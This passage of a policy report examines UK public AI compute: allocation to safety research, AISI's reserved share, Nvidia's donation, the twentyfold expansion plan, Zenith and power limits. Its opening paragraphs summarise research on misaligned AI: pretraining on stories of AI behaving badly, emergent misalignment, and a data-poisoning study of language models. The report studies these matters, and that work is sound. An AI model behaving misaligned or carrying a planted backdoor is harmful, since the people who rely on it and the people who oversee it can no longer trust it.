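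The bad examples had much less effect than popular accounts suggest. Emma Hindley, the DSIT official responsible for the AIRR, said on the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's 2026 podcast *Node to Node* that an AI shown the Terminator as a role model becomes less cooperative. In the main experiment, the extra bad stories raised misalignment by six percentage points on the covered questions and had no effect on the held-back ones. After post-training, the version trained on those stories was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Bad stories had a more lasting effect when the team added them near the end of training.

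Bristol's account also says that "just 0.1%" of positive synthetic data had a strong effect. That figure is correct for a follow-up experiment, but the results in the table took about 1%. In the follow-up, the team added 500 million synthetic tokens near the end of training, or roughly 0.1% of all the training data. After post-training, a model trained on these tokens at the very end gave 15.2% misaligned answers, compared with 13.2% for one trained on ten times as many throughout. The 0.1% figure is a little misleading, though, because synthetic text made up half of the training data in that last stage.

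Picking one of two answers is also very different from how an AI agent behaves when doing real work, which models of this size can't do. The good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four points and didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The team had the resources for only one training run per version, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Two more runs of each would have taken about 160,000 GPU hours, a third of one per cent of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. Even so, Bristol reports that OpenAI has used Geodesic's synthetic data in its own experiments.

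### How other safety researchers get time

Each Geodesic run needed twice as many hours as a full Gateway award. Bristol lists the study as joint work with AISI, which employed one of the authors, so the time probably came from AISI's share. Partnering with AISI is a good route to computing time for groups that share its research interests. AISI also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers, and a team could presumably use part of a grant to rent GPUs.

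Everyone else depends on the general calls, and most of their priority lists omit safety. The UK government's June 2025 call was for fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security, and only universities and public research bodies could apply. UKRI's list for AI Open Access was materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies and "AI-driven research and scientific discovery". A safety team could try to fit its proposal under the last of these, or under "digital and technologies" at Gateway. Hindley says the calls are open to all kinds of science, including research on AI itself, and nothing in the lists forbids a safety project. But fit with the priorities counts towards the score, so a safety project is at a disadvantage against a fusion project of equal quality.

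According to the UK government's *AI open access call*, the cost-sharing rule for companies also applies to non-profit groups, while universities are exempt. If UKRI valued the hours at £1.40 each, a small non-profit that wanted to repeat the poisoning study as industrial research would need about £130,000 of its own money. It might avoid the charge by presenting the work as fundamental research.

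Companies can apply to Sovereign AI, whose topics include ways for businesses to manage the risks of AI agents. This suits start-ups selling monitoring products, but not teams that want to publish their findings. Competition is also strong. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for a total of over 67 million GPU hours, which is more than Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

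Oddly, safety is a stated purpose of Isambard-AI's grant but is missing from most of the lists officials use to allocate its time. UKRI could correct this with a yearly safety call of 1 million GPU hours, which would take about 2% of the machine's time and be enough for four studies the size of the poisoning study. The call would also support researchers whose ideas AISI doesn't share, which partnerships are unlikely to do.

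### Whether AISI should have a reserved share

The main argument for reserving time is that some safety questions are urgent. If a developer releases a powerful open-weight model, anyone can download it and start removing its safeguards that day, and AISI would be of little use if it had to wait for a call that opens for six weeks a year. Some of its work is also unsuitable for outside review. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for AISI, argues that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. It also notes that developers' own safety research follows no common standard. Private investors will tend to fund too little safety research, because its findings are useful to everyone but hard to sell.

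But reserved GPUs may stand idle while other teams queue. AISI is also exempt from the test DSIT set for everyone else, that time should go to projects with credible plans and clear outcomes. It could instead rent commercial GPUs when it needs them, since providing even 10% of Isambard-AI costs only about a tenth of AISI's budget. It also may not need much computing time if its main work is testing closed models.

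Bristol could make use of the idle time by letting other teams run interruptible jobs on AISI's GPUs until AISI wants them back. Renting is a reasonable backup, but it is less suitable for secret work, and commercial prices would probably be higher. The lack of scrutiny is the more serious objection, and it comes from keeping the size of the share secret. The studies above suggest that a few per cent of the machine can support a good deal of useful research, so a modest reserved share seems justified, provided that AISI publishes how many hours it gets and how many it uses.

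### Nvidia's donation

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia promised British AI safety researchers computing worth $250 million over five years. The researchers will get computing capacity rather than cash, supplied by British cloud companies that work with Nvidia (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026). Most of it will go to university laboratories studying the safety of AI agents. Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026) names Imperial College London among the recipients, and Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) adds Oxford and UCL. When the commitment was announced, Nvidia had not said how it would divide the computing among the recipients.

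How much computing this provides depends on what the cloud companies charge. At $2.50 per GPU hour, $50 million a year would buy 20 million hours, about two fifths of what Isambard-AI can supply. At $5, it would buy half that. Either amount is far more than outside safety researchers are likely to get from the AIRR, so a single company could soon provide most of the computing for academic safety research in Britain.

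Nvidia has an interest in what that research finds because it sells chips to the companies whose models the researchers will study and makes models of its own, one of which Geodesic used to write its synthetic documents. Nvidia would sell more chips if the research made agents safe enough for businesses to trust, and fewer if it supported limits on the size of training runs. Nvidia can influence the research without interfering with anyone's results. It has already chosen agents as the subject, and laboratories that hope for a renewal in 2031 may avoid questions that would annoy it.

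Company involvement doesn't have to spoil research. Anthropic's staff helped to run the poisoning study, and its result was awkward for every company that trains on web text, Anthropic included. The government isn't a neutral sponsor either, since it also wants AI to bring economic growth. Much will depend on who picks the projects, whether Nvidia sees papers before publication, and whether it can withdraw the computing early. The universities could protect themselves by having an independent panel choose the projects and by publishing the agreement. Researchers would still need another source of computing for questions that Nvidia would rather not support, and at present the AIRR offers those outside AISI 10,000 GPU hours at a time.

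## The plan to expand the resource twentyfold, and the objections to it

In August 2024, a month after winning the general election, the Labour government withdrew £1.3 billion that the Conservatives had promised for computing. About £800 million of this was for an "exascale" supercomputer in Edinburgh, one that reaches an exaFLOPS at 64-bit precision. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on housing it. The other £500 million was for enlarging the AIRR. The government kept the original £300 million, so work continued in Bristol and Cambridge.

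Labour ministers said their predecessors had announced the projects without budgeting for them. The Conservatives replied that the commitment was real and the money would have come. Salmon calls the arguments over Edinburgh "protracted", and they are partly about what counts as a budget. The spending settlement of the time ended in March 2025, and most of the spending would have come later, when departments had no agreed budgets. Labour was probably right that nobody had set the money aside, but governments often announce long projects before doing so.

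The government changed course within a year. In January 2025 it accepted a recommendation to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, and the Spending Review that June provided up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In July DSIT published the Compute Roadmap, which put spending on the AIRR at over £1 billion. The new sum for Edinburgh is close to the old one, so the pause saved little money and delayed the project by at least ten months. The 2025 promises are firmer than the earlier ones because the new settlement covers capital spending until March 2030. But DSIT expects spending on the expansion to exceed £300 million in 2029, and the next general election must take place by August of that year.

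### How DSIT plans to reach 420 exaFLOPS

The target is to expand the resource from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. The starting figure matches Isambard-AI's capacity alone, so DSIT doesn't seem to have counted Dawn.

The plan centres on new supercomputers for training large models. DSIT also intends to rent cloud computing, mainly for inference and for work that splits easily into separate jobs. It wants private companies to help design and build the new machines, and perhaps to operate them, as long as the state controls who gets access. It has promised to buy from several chipmakers and to keep some capacity for experimental chips.

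The Roadmap doesn't specify how many bits the numbers must have when DSIT measures the 420 exaFLOPS. Many new GPUs can work with 4-bit numbers about twice as fast as with 8-bit ones, so if DSIT were falling short, it could close much of the gap by counting 4-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones. A target in GPU hours on one named chip would be harder to meet by changing the measure.

### Zenith, the first addition

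In April 2026, nine months after the Roadmap, Narayan told Parliament that Isambard-AI and Dawn each had the same number of GPUs as at launch. The first addition to the AIRR was Zenith, in Cambridge. The UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) announced £36 million for it in January and promised six times Cambridge's existing AIRR capacity by spring. It ranked 68th on the June TOP500, and the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* dates early access from August, a few months after the spring target.

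Zenith's TOP500 entry lists 156,672 cores, including the compute units inside its GPUs. Each node has 128 conventional cores and eight AMD MI355X GPUs with 256 compute units each, or 2,176 in all, so the total corresponds to exactly 72 nodes and 576 GPUs. AMD rates each GPU at about 10 petaFLOPS at 8-bit precision with sparsity, which gives Zenith about 5.8 AI exaFLOPS. On the TOP500's 64-bit test it scored 34.8 petaFLOPS, less than twice Dawn's 19.5, so the promised sixfold increase must refer to low-precision work.

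Accounts differ on whether Zenith replaced Dawn. National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* calls Zenith the "upgraded version" of Dawn. But Zenith consists of new nodes with chips from a different manufacturer, and in July 2026 the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* page described both machines as part of the AIRR. Dawn was still on the TOP500 in November, at 117th. The UK government's AIRR page listed Dawn until at least late August, but has since replaced it with Zenith. Dawn therefore seems to have kept running after Zenith's launch, but to be no longer offered through the AIRR.

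Electricity may be the reason. The University of Cambridge's *West Cambridge Data Centre Upgrade and Planned Disruption* describes a plan to raise the data hall's capacity from 1.3 to 1.8 megawatts in April 2026. Zenith's GPUs alone can draw about 0.8 megawatts, more than the upgrade adds, and the hall also holds other university systems. If Zenith is in the same hall, there may not be enough power to run everything at full load. Before Zenith arrived, a cooling failure at the site in August 2025, three weeks after the AIRR's official launch, stopped jobs overnight and then for a weekend.

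If Zenith has taken Dawn's place, the number of GPU hours available in Cambridge has fallen from about 9 million a year to 5 million, although each GPU can do much more computation in an hour. AIRR users also share Zenith with a second programme, the National Compute Resource. Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer* reports that £16 million came from DSIT and £20 million from UKRI, but neither programme appears to have published how they divide the time.

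The new chips should at least be easier to use than Dawn's. The University of Cambridge says that code written for Nvidia chips in PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use, generally runs unchanged on Zenith. One common tool for spreading a job over several nodes doesn't yet work on Zenith. Buying from AMD also reduces the AIRR's dependence on Nvidia, which Narayan gave as a reason for the purchase.

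Zenith's price is an early sign of whether £1 billion will be enough.

| | AI exaFLOPS | Cost | Cost per exaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 21 | £225–300 million | £11–14 million |
| Zenith | About 5.8 | £36 million | About £6 million |
| Planned growth to 2030 | 399 | Just over £1 billion | About £2.5 million |

The comparison is rough, because the £36 million may leave out running costs that Isambard-AI's total includes, but DSIT needs the price per exaFLOPS to fall to about two fifths of what it paid for Zenith. That is plausible for machines bought in 2028 or 2029, since the price of a given amount of computing has been falling every year. Falling prices also give DSIT a reason to buy late, which would leave researchers short of capacity for most of the decade. Including all of Zenith, the AIRR has reached about 27 exaFLOPS, or 6% of the target, with four years left.

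### The cloud service, Bristol's bid and Edinburgh

DSIT's Emma Hindley told the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's podcast in mid-2026 that her team was working to bring a cloud system online and to build "another really big machine" in the next few years. The government does not seem to have said how much cloud capacity it will buy, though it listed a cloud access call for a time. Hindley also said she was trying to guess what scientists will want from the next system in four or five years, which suggests the big machine will arrive close to the 2030 deadline, if not after it.

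Bristol would like to host the expansion. Olson reports that the university wants money for a larger machine in the field opposite Isambard-AI, where it has secured access to ten times as much power. McIntosh-Smith puts this at 50 megawatts and compares it with the roughly 40 used by the world's fastest supercomputer, in China. On the podcast, he claimed only a "route to" 50 megawatts and said that whether to fill the site with one huge computer was "quite a big question".

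Edinburgh's new machine is outside the AIRR, but it is funded from the same £2 billion for public compute and will run AI work alongside simulations. DSIT planned for it to open in 2027. According to EPCC (2026), the university's supercomputing centre, procurement began only at the end of July 2026. EPCC expects a winning bidder early in 2027 and a working service in the first quarter of 2028. Builders are still on schedule with the computer's room, which can supply it with 24 megawatts, about 14 times what Edinburgh Airport uses.

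The delay hurts because the old machine, ARCHER2, has gone. NCAS's *ARCHER2 end of service* (2026) gave 21 November 2026 as its decommissioning date, which leaves Britain without a national machine for large simulations for over a year. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, wrote that UKRI had "inexplicably" decided on this. He did credit the slow progress with giving researchers time to rewrite many of their programs for GPUs. Some of ARCHER2's users may be able to move to Zenith or to European machines. Even so, the gap is one of the "cliff-edges" that the Roadmap promised a funding model to prevent.

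### Whether twentyfold is enough

Twenty Isambard-AIs would contain about 109,000 GPUs. Anthropic already has access to twice that number at the Tennessee data centre, so if everything goes to plan, Britain's whole public resource in 2030 will be about half the size of what one company could use at one site in 2026. The comparison is approximate because the chips differ. The gap in spending is even wider: DSIT notes that the largest cloud companies committed over $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025 alone, more than a hundred times the £2 billion that Britain plans to spend by 2030. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) expects the necessary capital, compute and power to be within reach of only a handful of countries by the end of the decade.

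Geodesic's researchers got about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ calculations out of each GPU hour on Isambard-AI. At that rate, the full machine could do about 4.5 × 10²⁴ in 30 days. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Isambard-AI would need between four and five months for that, with no other users, and a resource twenty times larger would need about a week. In 2030, the expanded AIRR could therefore quickly retrain a seven-year-old model but not train a leading one.

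DSIT never claimed it would. The Roadmap says public machines will make up only a small share of Britain's computing capacity, with private data centres supplying the rest. McIntosh-Smith replied to the comparison with Anthropic by saying that people can still build something good enough on a smaller machine. That applies to most of what people do on the AIRR, including the poisoning study.

A bigger resource could be used to test whether that study's result holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, which nobody outside the companies knows. By the same arithmetic, training one model of 70 billion parameters on the standard amount of text would take about 510,000 GPU hours, and training a dozen would take 6 million. That is about an eighth of Isambard-AI for a year, which no national service could easily give one team. The same experiment would use well under 1% of a year's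 capacity on a resource twenty times the size.

Scientists' use of AI assistants is another reason to doubt that research will keep needing little compute. McIntosh-Smith said his staff use AI to write code "way more than even we expected", and Bristol is about to add a service that runs models for researchers on request. Training a model takes many GPUs for a few weeks, whereas a scientist who works with an AI assistant needs some every day. This daily demand grows with the number of scientists, and Britain has far more scientists than the roughly 4,000 people who have used Isambard-AI.

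So the expansion is worth having for research, even though it won't put Britain among the leading developers. Ministers weaken the case for it by presenting it as a way to "compete with the biggest players", as Narayan did when he announced the money for Zenith.

### How much compute Britain will need

techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, from the technology industry's trade body, complained that the planned growth of the AIRR did not seem to be "based on a deeper understanding" of the country's needs. The government has since commissioned a forecast from Technopolis, which it published almost two years after adopting the target. By Salmon's account, Technopolis puts current British demand at 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, measured in Nvidia H100s, and expects 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of today's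 demand for advanced compute.

These numbers don't fit together. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion GPU hours, and Isambard-AI and Dawn together could supply about 57 million, roughly 1% of that. Britain's other national machines can't make up the difference. Writing "billion" for "million" wouldn't explain the mismatch either, because 33 to 40 million hours is less than Isambard-AI can supply on its own. The two figures probably measure different things. Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, the survey for the study, asked people which computers they use, and the 15% may be a share of the use they reported. The figure in billions looks more like an estimate for the whole economy, including commercial AI services that run abroad.

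The forecast for 2031 doesn't show how much computing capacity Britain should build. It equals about 125 million H100s running all year. At Isambard-AI's rate of 0.9 kilowatts per GPU, they would need around 115 gigawatts, more than three times the country's average electricity demand. The forecast could still be right as a measure of computation done for British users, because newer chips will each do the work of several H100s and much of the computation will happen overseas.

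The growth rate of demand is more useful, but the government has published two conflicting forecasts. Technopolis expects demand to grow about thirtyfold in five years, or roughly 100% a year. In July 2025 the UK government expected it to grow 5.7 times by 2035, or about 19% a year. A twentyfold expansion of the AIRR over five years is 82% a year. Even if the AIRR hits that target, it will meet a smaller share of demand in 2030 than it does now if Technopolis is right, but a share about eight times larger if the earlier forecast is right. AI use has grown so fast since 2025 that 19% a year already looks much too low, but Technopolis's figure relies on a survey that over-represents users of national machines, which is weak evidence for a rate as high as 100%.

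### Electricity

Adding 399 exaFLOPS would take about 40,000 GPUs of the kind in Zenith. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw about 55 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage or the rest of the computer. Later chips should need less power for the same work. At an assumed price of 20p per kilowatt hour, 55 megawatts would cost nearly £100 million a year, about a third of what DSIT expects to spend on the expansion in 2029.

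Getting a grid connection may be harder than paying the bill. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) describes a private data centre, planned to start at 50 megawatts and grow to 90, that may not have enough power this decade. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*, identifies the company as Nscale and attributes the delay to the grid. Nscale's project isn't part of the AIRR, but it is about the size of machine the AIRR needs. Bristol's claim to a nearby 50 megawatts is therefore valuable, and working with private partners saves less time than DSIT hoped, because they wait in the same queue.

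Loughborough University's *Scaling AI Computing and Infrastructure within Net Zero Goals* objects that the expansion will add to electricity demand just as Britain is trying to move heating and transport onto the grid. It recommends considering a cap on the energy that public AI computing may use unless the supply is linked to renewables. Isambard-AI already runs on a renewable tariff, so it would be exempt from such a cap. But a renewable tariff doesn't by itself lead to new wind farms, so the condition would need to be stricter to change much.

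DSIT responds that it will look for new ways to power AI, including advanced nuclear reactors, and will create AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps data centres get planning permission and power. New reactors are unlikely to help by 2030, but the zones might if they move public machines up the queue for power.

### Renting, and replacing old chips

The government could rent all the capacity instead of building any. If renting costs $2.50 per GPU hour (about £1.90), the lower of the two prices used above for Nvidia's donation, Isambard-AI is cheaper as long as it is busy more than about two thirds of the time. It is busy over 90% of the time. The advantage shrinks if rental prices fall, because a buyer pays for five years of computing at the start. If rental prices averaged $1.70 per GPU hour over the machine's life, Isambard-AI would save nothing even at full use.

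Renting also gives users newer chips, and the government can stop when demand drops. It is less suitable for sensitive health data and for training runs that need thousands of closely linked GPUs. DSIT's mix of owned machines for steady, heavy work and rented ones for peaks is therefore sensible. It would be easier to defend if the government published what it pays per GPU hour for each type.

Owned machines also wear out at the same time. Isambard-AI's grant ends in December 2029, so the AIRR may lose its largest machine just as the twentyfold target falls due. In June 2026, Narayan told an MP that the department held no central record of when the chips in the two original clusters were bought. The universities will know the dates, but the department should know them too, because it has promised "regular refresh cycles".

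McIntosh-Smith said on the podcast that Britain finds it very hard to plan 10 or 20 years ahead, and that Japan does this well. The Roadmap's promise of stable, multi-year funding is meant to fix that. If £1 billion of equipment lasts five years, keeping the AIRR at its new size will cost around £200 million a year at constant prices. The government has not yet set budgets beyond March 2030.
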